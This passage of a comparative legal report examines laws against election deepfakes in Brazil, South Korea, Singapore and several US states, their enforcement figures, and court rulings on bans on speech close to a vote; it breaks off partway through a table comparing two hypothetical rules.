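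The scam adverts also show that a rule about candidates' faces and voices leaves out a lot. A false claim that people can vote online could cause somebody to lose their vote, and it can be made without showing a candidate or using AI. Other electoral rules have to deal with such claims.

The best-documented intervention before the runoff came the day before the 72-hour window opened, so it did not test the ban. On Wednesday 21 October, Nunes Marques suspended 20 posts against Lula, according to Estado de Minas' *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026). Lula's campaign had complained of an organised effort by members of congress to share deepfakes. The order covered posts by Flávio Bolsonaro and three federal deputies, and forbade all four to publish them again. The complaint cited 32 profiles with a combined 1.4 million followers and 23,800 posts, so the order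 dealt with a small part of their output.

The rule on copies also required platforms that knew of the order to remove substantially equivalent posts by other people. If they did so, the order could have affected many more posts than the 20 it directly covered.

The court sometimes restrained platforms as well. The week before, it had forbidden Meta to restrict the reach of posts about Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro. A platform can distort a campaign by limiting a whole category of posts about candidates, even if it deletes nothing. Estado de Minas also reported that the court had considered blocking both candidates' WhatsApp channels, and that Nunes Marques backed away from the idea after it became public.

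Lula's campaign won more of the first-round legal disputes than its opponents did, but in the runoff it complained about Nunes Marques's conduct, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Guerra jurídica no 1º turno teve Nossa Senhora, debate e mais vitórias* (2026). One side may have had stronger cases, so the number of wins doesn't show whether the court was fair. To judge its fairness, researchers would need to compare similar complaints from both campaigns and see how long each took.

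The most important figures on the 72-hour ban are not readily available: how many posts broke it in either round, how many posts the platforms removed and how quickly, and how many removals were mistakes. Assessments of the runoff weekend are even scarcer. It is therefore too early to call the ban a success or a failure. A calm election day would not show that it worked or failed, since most elections pass without a late deepfake that changes the result.

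The platforms may already hold some of the missing figures. The resolution requires platforms that want to sell political promotion in Brazil to write compliance plans with measurable indicators. The TSE set out the details in *Portaria nº 463* (2026), published in its official journal on 29 July, less than ten weeks before the first round. Boselli and colleagues had warned in March that the resolution doesn't clearly require anyone to publish these plans, and that companies that don't sell political promotion wouldn't need one.

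## Longer bans in South Korea, Singapore and US states

South Korea forbids realistic AI-made campaign material for the 90 days before a vote, while Brazil's ban begins 72 hours before voting ends. Singapore's ban begins when the state formally calls an election, and those in US states range from 30 to 120 days. The laws differ even more in what they forbid. South Korea's ban applies whether the content is true or false, while Texas punishes only fake videos made to deceive.

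### South Korea: 90 days, true or false

South Korea's parliament passed article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act in December 2023. Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) includes a translation. From 90 days before an election until election day, the article bans anyone from producing, editing, distributing, screening or posting, for campaigning, AI-made sounds, images or videos that are "difficult to distinguish from reality". The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (up to about US$34,000).

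The 90-day ban applies even if the content is neither false nor harmful, and even if it is labelled or the person shown has consented. Before the 90 days begin, campaigns may use realistic AI content if they label it.

According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), the committee drafting the law at first leaned towards allowing labelled AI content throughout. It changed course after member Jang Dong-hyeok argued that fake videos are hard to define in law and easy to abuse. The Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee* reported that legislators looked at California and Texas, which then had windows of 60 and 30 days. However, the 90-day period came from an existing rule that stops legislators from publishing reports on their own work shortly before a general election, not from how long it takes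 to refute a fake.

The ban also covers uses that a candidate has approved. In the 2022 presidential race, Yoon Suk Yeol's party promoted him with a cheeky AI avatar that answered questions and was popular with younger voters. That June, some of the party's local candidates used an avatar of Yoon to make it seem he had endorsed them. Under the present law, both the open gimmick and the deceptive endorsement would be crimes in the last 90 days before an election if the avatar looked real enough.

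The law does not expressly exempt news or satire, but it applies only to content with a campaigning purpose, which gives them some protection. The National Election Commission's casebook for the 2026 local elections, *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), defines campaigning as acts meant to get someone elected or to prevent their election, and excludes simple expressions of opinion. A television report that shows a deepfake in order to expose it is therefore probably safe. A realistic parody is at greater risk, because its maker may well want to lose the candidate votes. The Commission told web portals that a video breaks the law if there is any possibility that voters will misunderstand it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*.

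The target of a late fake can reply more freely in South Korea than under most election silence laws. Official campaigning for the 2026 local elections ended on 2 June, the day before the vote, but the casebook allows campaigning on websites and by email and text message at any time. But candidates may send automated bulk texts only eight times in a campaign, so someone who has used all eight can't text a denial to the whole district.

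The ban has not always been able to cover the full 90 days before a vote. The law took effect on 29 January 2024 (The Korea Times, 2024), 72 days before that year's general election. The 2025 presidential election came 60 days after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, so nobody knew 90 days beforehand that it would take place.

### What the Korean counts show

South Korea's National Election Commission searches for deepfakes itself and asks platforms to delete them. It counted fewer than 400 in the 2024 general election and 10,510 in the 2025 presidential election. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, it had requested 8,832 deletions by 20 May and 10,319 by 27 May, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. That was about 212 requests a day between those dates. At that pace, the total would have reached about 11,800 by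 election day.

These figures don't show how many posts the platforms deleted, how quickly, or how many people had already seen them. Several requests could also concern copies of the same fake.

The totals are also a poor measure of how much of the material was harmful, because the ban covers harmless content too. In May 2026, thousands of people viewed an AI image of a man seen from behind, carrying shopping bags through a market. He resembled Cho Kuk, a party leader who was running for parliament, and wore a jacket from Cho's party. Cho's campaign denied making the image. The image had no obvious victim, but the ban can cover realistic, flattering pictures of this kind. Officials say people often ask why they interfere with posts that fans make to show support.

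The rise since 2024 is also a poor measure of how fast deepfakes are spreading. AI tools improved, but officials also searched harder. In December 2025 the Commission set up a 440-member team to deal with false information and defamation, and it now uses a detection program called Aegis. Local elections fill thousands of posts at once, so there are many more candidates to imitate. Officials still have trouble finding deepfakes in group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app.

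Very few deletion requests led to action against a person. By 20 May 2026, the Commission had issued 32 warnings, filed two criminal complaints and requested one investigation, or about one action for every 250 requests. Police had caught 51 people in 32 deepfake cases by election day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault*. Sixteen cases involved altered video, 15 involved images and only one involved a voice. Faked voices may be rare in South Korea or may circulate mostly in private chats.

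The time limit for prosecuting most offences from the June elections ran out on 3 December 2026, so final police figures are now available.

| | Presidential election, June 2025 | Local elections, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion requests | 10,510 | 10,319, a week before the vote |
| People investigated for deepfake campaigning | 26 | 87 |
| People police sent to prosecutors | 3 | 26 |

Deepfake suspects made up only about 1% of the 8,192 people police investigated over the local elections, according to 최 (2026), *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*. Prosecutors indicted 1,947 people, 254 of them for smears, according to 윤 (2026), *6·3 지선 선거사범 1947명 기소...당선자 138명*, but these totals don't show how many cases involved deepfakes.

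Several of the best-known cases did not depend on the 90-day ban. In December 2025, a local election office fined two people 5 million won each under the deepfake rules, according to MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025). The 90-day window for the June elections did not open until 5 March 2026.

In February 2026, a would-be candidate for district mayor in Ulsan posted a video styled as a news report, with an AI-made anchor. It claimed that Time magazine had picked the candidate to lead the district. A court imposed a fine of 2 million won (about US$1,400), according to Segye Ilbo's *타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가* (2026). The offence, using a deepfake to publish false information, is also a crime outside the ban period.

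A third case began inside the window. OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation* (2026) describes allegations that a campaign for governor of South Gyeongsang made deepfakes to defame an opponent. Prosecutors have charged ten people, but the charges listed in 정's *박완수 도지사 캠프 관계자 등 10명 재판 넘겨져* (2026) concern payments for promotional videos and interference by public officials.

A complaint from the 2025 presidential election fits the 90-day ban better. The complaint was about images of candidates in prison uniforms, posted 35 times, and ten YouTube videos with AI-made newsreaders, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*. Unlike Brazil's 72-hour ban, the Korean law clearly covers an invented newsreader who campaigns, because it doesn't require the content to show a candidate or public figure.

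### Singapore: from the writ to the close of polls

Singapore's parliament passed a narrower ban on 15 October 2024, as Singapore Law Watch's *Bill passed to counter digitally manipulated content deepfakes during elections* reported. It took effect in January 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads* (2025). The ban applies from the writ of election, which formally starts the process, until polls close. In 2025 that period lasted 18 days, from 15 April to 3 May.

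Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) set these conditions for an offence:

- Somebody publishes online election advertising, which in Singapore can include unpaid posts.
- The material shows a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do.
- It is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it.
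- Somebody made it at least partly by digital means.

The last condition covers ordinary editing as well as AI, whereas the Korean ban covers only material made with AI. Someone who splices a real recording to remove the word "not" can commit the offence. The bill also gives the example of a long pause inserted between two sentences the candidate really spoke. A false detail is therefore enough, even if it is unlikely to change a vote.

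The bill has no exception for labels or consent, but a clear label might prevent viewers from believing the material, which would take it outside the offence. It is less clear whether a campaign could use AI to dub its own candidate into another language, because the candidate did not speak those words in that language.

The bill exempts election news from authorised news agencies and private messages between individuals. It has no exemption for satire, but it does not cover an obvious cartoon, which fails the realism test. People who share a fake can also be liable, unless they prove that they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was false. The maximum penalty for an individual is a S$1,000 fine and 12 months in prison.

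The main remedy is a direction from the Returning Officer, the official who runs the election. Mothership's *For next GE, RO can direct removal of online election ad* (2024) explains that the officer can order the removal of election material or block users in Singapore from seeing it. The 2024 bill extended this power to manipulated content and raised the maximum fine for a social media company that disobeys to S$1 million. No court has to approve the order first. The bill doesn't set a deadline for the officer's decision.

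Candidates can request a direction and declare that the material is false. A candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration commits an election offence. The person in a recording often knows best whether it is real, and the penalty is a sensible way to discourage politicians from calling a genuine recording a deepfake. But if a candidate lies anyway, the recording may stay offline until after the vote.

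Singapore's law protects only candidates and, before nominations close, people who have paid their deposit and agreed to have their names published on an official list. It would not cover a fake like the Macri video in Buenos Aires, because Macri wasn't a candidate.

Singapore also has an election silence, which restricts campaigning on the day before the vote, called Cooling-off Day, and on polling day. In 2025, these were the last two days of the 18-day window. A candidate could still ask the Returning Officer to remove a fake, and news organisations could still report on it, but the candidate had less freedom to campaign in reply.

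There is little public evidence of how the deepfake offence worked in Singapore's 2025 election. In the best-known order of the campaign, in late April, officials told Meta to block Facebook posts by foreigners, including two Malaysian politicians. The 2024 law had extended the Returning Officer's powers to such posts, but they were not deepfakes. The digital ministry's statement *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* notes that the government could already act against online falsehoods under another law. Even if few deepfakes appeared during the election, that would therefore be weak evidence that the new offence had deterred anyone.

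### The United States: bans and disclaimers

According to *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026), 31 US states had passed laws on election deepfakes by late 2026. Most of these laws allow a deepfake if it carries a disclaimer. Michigan, for example, requires one during the 90 days before an election. Texas and Minnesota passed bans that apply even to deepfakes with a disclaimer.

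Texas passed its ban in 2019. The law covers fabricated videos that show a real person doing something that never happened, if they are distributed within 30 days of an election. The maker must have intended to deceive, and also to injure a candidate or influence the result. This intent requirement protects most satire without a special exemption. The law doesn't cover audio alone. The Šimečka recording was a faked conversation over still photographs, so it isn't clear that the Texas law would cover it.

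Minnesota's law covers fake speech. It applies to people who spread a realistic deepfake without the consent of the person shown, if they know it is fake or recklessly ignore the possibility, and intend to hurt a candidate or influence the vote. The ban originally covered the 90 days before every election. Since 2024, the window for primaries and general elections has opened when absentee voting begins, usually 46 days before the vote. The 90-day window remains for party nominating conventions. X has challenged the law in court.

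California's AB 2839, passed in 2024, had the longest of these windows, from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it. It covered "materially deceptive" content that was digitally created or altered. Almost anyone who received such content could sue, and courts could award damages and order people to stop distributing it. Satire was lawful only with a label. A federal court blocked the law in 2024 and struck it down in 2025.

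The best-known late attack in the United States came days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, when thousands of people received phone calls in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden urged them not to vote. Prosecutors charged the consultant responsible under older laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The federal communications regulator fined him US$6 million, but a jury acquitted him of all the state charges in June 2025. His defence had argued that the laws did not apply, partly because Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. The Texas ban would not have covered the calls either, because it applies only to video.

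The midterms of 3 November 2026 have provided little evidence on how well the state laws work, because only a month has passed and criminal cases can take much longer. The false video about James Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate, appeared 14 days before the vote, inside the state's 30-day window. To bring a case, a prosecutor would have to identify its maker and show that the video depicted a real person doing something that never happened. With a video linked to Russia, even a successful investigation might not lead to an arrest.

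Some American fakes don't show a candidate. Powers Gardner and Cleland cite a report from Los Angeles County's registrar that people used AI to alter footage of ballot counting during California's June primary to support claims of fraud. Singapore's law would not cover such a video unless it also misrepresented a candidate.

### Who can act, and how fast

The table compares the main parts of each law. It shows California's law as it stood before the court struck it down and Minnesota's as amended in 2024.

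| | South Korea | Singapore | Texas | Minnesota | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window before the vote | 90 days | From the writ; 18 days in 2025 | 30 days | From the start of absentee voting | 120 days |
| Content | Realistic AI-made sound, images or video | Realistic digital fakes of candidates | Fake video of a real person | Realistic fake speech or conduct | Deceptive digital content |
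| Must it be false? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State of mind | Purpose of campaigning | Should have known it was election advertising | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or sway the vote | Knowing or reckless, with intent to injure a candidate or sway the vote | Knowing or reckless |
| Does a label make it lawful? | No | Not expressly | Not expressly | No | For satire |
| Who is liable | Anyone who makes or shares it | Publishers; platforms that disobey orders | Whoever makes it and has it distributed | Anyone who spreads it | Distributors |
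| Main remedy | Deletion requests, prison or fines | Removal or blocking orders | Prosecution | Prosecution or court order | Private lawsuits |

Singapore's procedure has the fewest steps, because one official can receive a complaint and order removal. South Korea's election commission can act before anyone complains, which may save more time than a quick ruling, but its published counts don't show how long deletions take. Texas's deepfake offence allows only for prosecution after the harm has occurred. A Minnesota court can order someone to stop spreading a deepfake, but the person seeking the order must first know whom to sue.

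Criminal cases take much longer to resolve. The Korean court imposed its fine over the Time video about ten months after the complaint, and the New Hampshire acquittal came 17 months after the calls.

### Whether a long window helps against a late fake

In the last two days before a vote, a 90-day ban forbids the same content as an equally broad three-day ban. The longer ban doesn't give the target of an attack more time to reply or make an anonymous attacker easier to find. Most of the days it adds fall when reporters and opponents still have weeks to respond.

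In the earlier worked example, little belief in a fake remained after three days of checking, so a ban that starts months earlier adds little protection against fakes that somebody checks. The case for a long window is stronger for fakes that nobody checks, because a law that led officials to find and remove them could help voters. A permanent ban on deceptive fakes could do the same.

Early voting is a more practical reason for a longer window. South Koreans could vote early on 29 and 30 May 2026. A window covering the 72 hours before polls closed would have opened on 31 May, after early voting had ended. Texas's 30-day window also covers early voting, which began 15 days before the 2026 midterms. Brazil has no early voting, so its shorter window doesn't have this gap. Minnesota's rule addresses the problem most directly because its window opens when voting starts.

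### The arguments over the Korean ban

A fixed window gives people clear notice. On 14 April 2026, seven weeks before the election, South Korea's prime minister publicly reminded voters of the ban (The Asia Business Daily, 2026). Campaigns also knew from the calendar when they had to stop using realistic AI material. In a snap election, such as the one in 2025, they have much less warning.

Defenders can also argue that a long window gives officials time to build and test detection tools before the final days. *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026) reported in March 2026 that a new detection model would be ready for the June vote. But officials can prepare without a ban. The Commission set up its special team three months before the window opened, and Britain tested a detection system without a ban on political deepfakes.

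A better argument for the Korean ban is that officials don't have to decide whether each post is true. That could save a lot of work when they are dealing with more than 200 posts a day, though they still have to judge whether each post was made with AI, looks real and is meant to campaign.

Open Net Korea filed a constitutional complaint against the ban on 1 October 2025. It argues that the law catches satire, AI reconstructions of real events and voters who use an invented face to campaign anonymously, and notes that South Korea already had a law against false statements about candidates. Its claim that the ban is unprecedented worldwide goes too far, since Brazil already had its year-round ban. But its objection about authorised uses is strong, because a candidate with little money may hire an actor to present a campaign video in the last 90 days before the vote but may not use a realistic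 AI presenter to read the same script.

Powers Gardner and Cleland similarly argue that conduct that is lawful in the US without AI should generally stay lawful with it. They would limit election deception laws to deliberate acts that cause concrete harm, such as impersonating a candidate or lying about when to vote, and apply them mainly to campaigns and paid consultants. This would protect ordinary users who share a clip, but it could fail to cover the anonymous people most likely to release a fake on the last evening before a vote.

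Critics also say the Korean ban has rarely led to prosecution. During the 2025 campaign, Asia News Network's *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea’s presidential election* reported that police had yet to indict anyone under it. The ban may still work without many prosecutions, because deleting a post quickly can protect voters better than a trial months later. But most people whose posts the Commission targets never have a judge decide whether they broke the law, and the Commission's totals don't show how many of its requests were mistakes.

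## How courts weigh bans on speech near a vote

The South Korean complaint is one of the latest of many cases about whether a state may restrict speech just before a vote. Since the 1960s, judges have struck down a ban on election-day editorials in Alabama, a three-day ban on new opinion polls in Canada, and deepfake laws in California and Hawaii. They have upheld other limits, most of which lasted a day or less or applied only near a polling place.

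### The objections to silence

Speech about an election is most valuable just before people vote and much less valuable the day after. If a newspaper learns on the last Friday that a candidate took a bribe, a strict silence law keeps the story from voters until they can no longer act on it. Defenders reply that a silence takes up only a day or two of a long campaign, and that everything published earlier remains available. That is a fair answer for routine campaigning, which usually repeats earlier messages by that point, but it doesn't address news that breaks during the silence.

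A silence law can block replies as well as attacks. A legislature can exempt replies, but then somebody has to decide where a reply ends. For example, a candidate who answers a fake recording about beer taxes will probably also want to explain the party's real tax policy.

A ban on replies favours whoever spoke last before it began. The Slovak silence of 2023 started 55 hours before the polls opened. Under a ban on every kind of reply, someone attacked an hour before the start would have had one hour to answer, rather than the 56 they would have had without a silence. Defenders can point out that somebody always gets the last word, and that without a silence it may come on the morning of the vote, when answering is even harder, but this argument works only if attackers obey the silence.

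Vague bans deter people from saying lawful things, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii describes a typical example. Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics to about 7,500 Facebook followers, wanted to publish an AI-made image of Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's governor, Josh Green. She decided not to because she would not add the label state law required and did not want to risk a penalty.

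Clearer wording would help, but the clearest rules are often the broadest. A ban on all AI-made content about candidates is easier to follow than a ban on "materially deceptive" content, though it also forbids far more.

### An editorial in Alabama and a polling place in Tennessee

On 6 November 1962, the people of Birmingham, Alabama, voted on whether to replace their city commission with a mayor and council. That morning the *Birmingham Post-Herald* published an editorial supporting the change. The authorities arrested the paper's editor, James Mills, under a state law against electioneering on election day. Alabama's highest court upheld the law because it protected voters from last-minute charges that nobody had time to answer or check. People now raise the same concern about deepfakes.

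In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on election-day campaigning protects voters from last-minute accusations. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the argument had a "fatal flaw" because the law let people make accusations until the last minute of the day before the vote, then made it a crime to answer them on election day, when an answer could still do some good.

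*Mills* is a strong precedent against any election silence law that also bans replies. It matters less for a rule that forbids only fakes, because the target can still reply at any time. The editorial in *Mills* was also an honest opinion, so the court did not have to consider deliberate lies.

Justice Black left states free to keep order around polling places. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee law that forbids campaigning within 100 feet (about 30 metres) of the entrance. Four of the five justices in the majority applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test to pass in American free-speech law, which requires the state to have a compelling reason for the law and to show that no less restrictive measure would work. The zone passed because it was small and states had long used such zones to protect voters from bribery and intimidation.

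A campaigner in Tennessee can keep talking to voters by moving 30 metres from the polling place, but people can read an online post in the queue or at home. The Tennessee case therefore gives little support to an online silence. Its more lasting contribution is the principle that states have a compelling interest in protecting voters from "confusion and undue influence", which judges now quote in deepfake cases.

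### Deepfake laws in American courts

Much of this litigation began with a video that Christopher Kohls, a political commentator, posted in July 2024. It was a mock campaign advert in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without the label. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal", according to Spoto (2025), in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. Newsom signed two deepfake bills that September, and Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

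| Law | Decision | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839: people who post deepfakes | Struck down in August 2025 as a violation of free speech and too vague | Permanent injunction |
| California, AB 2655: platforms that carry them | Struck down in August 2025 because federal law protects platforms | California appealed; both sides had filed briefs by March 2026 |
| Hawaii, Act 191: people who distribute them | Struck down in January 2026 | Permanent injunction |
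| Minnesota: challenge by Kohls and a state legislator | Appeal court refused to suspend the ban in February 2026 | Request for a rehearing filed in March 2026 |
| Minnesota: challenge by X | Judge rejected the claim about platform immunity in December 2025 | That ruling left the free-speech claim undecided |

American law protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor. States may punish lies that fall into long-established categories such as fraud and defamation, which normally require real harm to someone.

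In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that California's AB 2839 went well beyond those categories. The law covered fakes that were only "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate's chances, and it let people sue over fakes that had not harmed them. It also treated speech differently depending on its viewpoint, because it punished only fakes that harmed a candidate. Hawaii's law also covered fakes that helped a candidate, but the judge there observed that nobody is likely to sue over a fake that helped them.

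Both courts applied strict scrutiny and accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling aim. The laws failed because the states had not shown that milder measures wouldn't work. The alternatives included fact-checking, public education, a government database of fakes, existing laws on defamation and privacy, and replying to the fakes. Hawaii did not dispute that alternatives existed but argued that they would not work as well.

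The California judge, John Mendez, cited Community Notes and Grok as tools that were already countering misleading posts at scale. That is reasonable for most of the 120 days before a vote, but much less convincing for the last evening, given how slowly notes appear on X. Neither court had to rule on a law confined to the final two or three days, when the states' argument about speed would be strongest. (Hawaii's law ran for about nine months of every election year.)

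**Satire and labels.** California required AI-made satire to carry a label so large that it could fill the screen. Judge Mendez concluded that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". Hawaii required a video's label to stay visible throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii agreed that such a label would change the message. California also argued that its law didn't cover satire, but this failed because people had mistaken the plaintiffs' jokes for real recordings.

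The courts' objections to the size of the required labels are persuasive, but a law requiring smaller ones might still be struck down. Both judges treated any compulsory label on political satire as compelled speech and applied strict scrutiny. These rulings don't stop platforms from adding labels under their own rules.

Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes does not mention labels, but the Eighth Circuit appeal court ruled that Kohls had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because his video was labelled as parody. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces the court's reasoning. The statute covers only deepfakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, and the court found that a video labelled as parody does not meet that definition, so Kohls faced no threat from the law. In its request for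 a rehearing, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objects that the word "parody" was in the video's title but not in the video itself, and that the statute makes no exception for such labels.

The appeal court's reading protects satirists better than the statute's wording alone does, but not the people who share their work. Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator, reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the video. The judges thought the ban arguably covered that post, so she had standing. They still refused to suspend the law because she had waited 16 months to sue over a ban she had voted for. Sharing a video without its label may therefore be a crime even when the maker's original post is lawful. This is a serious problem for any rule that depends on labels, because people often share clips without their original titles.

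Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California's AB 2655 required large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. Judge Mendez struck the law down under Section 230, according to The Denver Gazette's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Congress could change Section 230, but a law requiring platforms to remove content would still face the free-speech objections. The 72-hour deadline would also have been too slow to stop most deepfakes posted just before a vote.

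X made a similar argument against Minnesota's ban and lost. Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reports that Judge Laura Provinzino had put X's constitutional claims on hold until the appeal court ruled on Kohls's case. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that she then dismissed the Section 230 claim. According to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025), she dismissed it because X had not shown that the law could harm it. Minnesota's law targets people who spread deepfakes and sets no removal deadline for platforms, so the ruling doesn't contradict the one in California.

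### When the lie is about voting itself

Many critics of deepfake laws accept a narrower ban on lies about how to vote. Mendez suggested that California could limit its law to provably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting, or to lies that actually interfere with voters. In a footnote to a 2018 decision about clothing in polling places, the Supreme Court said that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures.

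A ruling in August 2026 made even this kind of law less secure. Minnesota bans knowingly spreading false information within 60 days of an election with the intent to stop somebody from voting. The Minnesota Voters Alliance wanted to keep arguing that felons who have left prison but are still under supervision cannot vote. State law allows them to vote, but the group believes that law conflicts with the state constitution.

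In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Stras (2026) wrote for the Eighth Circuit that Minnesota's ban probably violates free speech when applied to the group. The court saw the dispute as a disagreement about law in which the state was punishing one side. It also reasoned more broadly that false statements about voting have never been a category of unprotected speech. Unlike a fraud law, the ban did not require anyone to have acted on the lie, only an attempt to mislead. The ban was also one-sided, since it would have let the group advertise that 16-year-olds can vote.

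The milder alternative was unusually good in this case because Minnesota has contact details for every felon under supervision and could have told them their rights. Election offices could not correct a fake video in the same way, because they have no list of everyone who has seen it.

Stras also objected to the part of the law that let a court order people in advance not to break it. Such an order is a prior restraint, meaning that it blocks speech before publication. American courts distrust prior restraints more than later penalties because a mistaken one keeps the public from ever hearing the speech. The danger grows as the election approaches, because the vote may be over before anyone reviews a temporary order issued within the 60 days, which would make the order final in practice. Every fast removal procedure has this problem to some degree, although an order against a specific post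 already online is less sweeping than one against future speech.

The ruling concerned a temporary order early in the case, and it binds federal courts only in Minnesota and six nearby states. But the court repeated that strict scrutiny applies to any regulation of false political speech, which makes Minnesota's separate deepfake ban harder to defend.

### Canada: one judge, two results

Canadian courts, like many others, use a proportionality test to judge limits on rights. They ask whether a limit has a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it and goes no further than needed, and whether its benefits outweigh its harm. The Supreme Court of Canada applied this test to two election blackouts and reached opposite results. Justice Michel Bastarache wrote the leading opinion both times.

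In *Thomson Newspapers v. Canada* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a ban on publishing new opinion polls in the last three days of a campaign. The majority accepted the government's aim of giving people time to criticise an inaccurate poll before they voted. But the ban also covered accurate polls, and there was little evidence that a bad poll misled many voters who had already seen dozens of others. The state could instead have required publishers to disclose how pollsters had conducted each survey, so that readers could judge it for themselves.

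In *R v. Bryan* (2007), the court upheld the ban on reporting early results, which Canada has since repealed. Several differences explain this:

- The ban on results delayed information by a few hours. Keeping a poll back until after the vote made it useless to voters.
- Early results would have given some voters information that others had lacked when they voted. Anyone could read a new poll, at least if they hadn't voted in advance.
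- Disclosure offered a milder way to deal with bad polls, but accurate results had no flaw to disclose.

The evidence of harm was weak in both cases, as the four dissenters in *Bryan* complained. The majority relied partly on surveys showing that Canadians thought it unfair for some voters to know early results. It was more willing to act on a plausible risk when the restriction lasted only a few hours.

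A third Canadian case, *Harper v. Canada* (2004), is closer to the problem of late attacks. The same court upheld a polling-day ban on adverts by outside groups, which lasted no more than 20 hours. The ban gave people time to respond to misleading adverts before voting. Alabama had made nearly the same argument in *Mills* and lost, but its law stopped a newspaper editorial, while Canada's left the press free to publish corrections. Being able to reply during a ban may therefore matter more than the ban's length.

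### European courts

In *Bowman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may need restrictions on speech around a vote "of a type which would not usually be acceptable". Phyllis Bowman, an anti-abortion campaigner, had distributed leaflets about candidates' views before the 1992 general election. British law forbade unauthorised people to spend more than £5 on such material. The court accepted the aim of keeping candidates equal, but held that the limit was so low that it almost completely stopped Bowman from reaching voters. Newspapers, meanwhile, remained free to support or oppose any candidate.

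Golos, a Russian election-monitoring group, ran an online map where people could report irregularities. Russia banned the publication of polls, forecasts and other election research for five days before voting, and a Moscow court fined Golos 30,000 roubles under the ban just before the parliamentary election of December 2011. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the group's freedom of expression. Reports of cheating are most useful while officials can still act on them, and the ban's vague definition of "research" let the authorities punish an election observer for doing its job.

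Neither judgment forbids a short silence period. The European Court of Human Rights looks closely at what a ban covers, how heavily the state punishes people and what they can still say. It ruled against Poland over Zenon Brzeziński's campaign booklet for the same reasons.

National courts have been stricter about poll bans than about campaign silence. Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down an eight-day ban on publishing polls in 2007 but upheld the much shorter campaign silence. According to Drugda's *50-day Silence Period on Publication of Opinion Polls Before Election in Slovakia* (2019), the court rejected a six-day poll ban in 2013, and Slovenia's court rejected a seven-day ban in 2011. Both courts accepted that voters may benefit from a short time to reflect, but found these periods too long. The Slovenian judges also questioned whether such bans still made sense in the digital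 age.

Slovakia went much further in November 2019, when its parliament overrode a presidential veto and extended the poll ban from 14 days to 50. Supporters argued that polls with very different results confused voters. Drugda notes that the ban would have covered almost half of the campaign. As in the Canadian case, publishers could instead have disclosed who paid for a poll, how many people took part and its margin of error. The Slovak Constitutional Court suspended the extension before the February 2020 election and later held it unconstitutional.

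Online accounts often say that Bulgaria's Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that election silence and poll bans both violate free speech, but they tend not to name a decision that anyone could check. Bulgaria has a silence period on polling day and the day before. This doesn't disprove the claim, since parliament could have reintroduced the rule after losing in court. But without the decision, nobody can tell what the judges struck down or why, so the Bulgarian example isn't usable evidence in an argument about silence laws.

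The poll cases are only a partial guide to deepfakes. Judges in those cases were protecting voters' access to mostly accurate information, which a convincing fake does not provide. The comparison is much closer when a deepfake law also covers labelled cartoons, honest translations or genuine recordings that someone wrongly calls fake.

### Two imagined rules

The table applies the same questions to two hypothetical laws. One bans all synthetic media for the last three days before a vote. The other makes it an offence, at any time in a campaign, to knowingly publish a realistic fake showing that a candidate has withdrawn.

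| | Ban on all synthetic media for three days | Ban on knowingly faking a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Protect voters from fakes that nobody can answer in time | Let people vote for anyone who is really standing |
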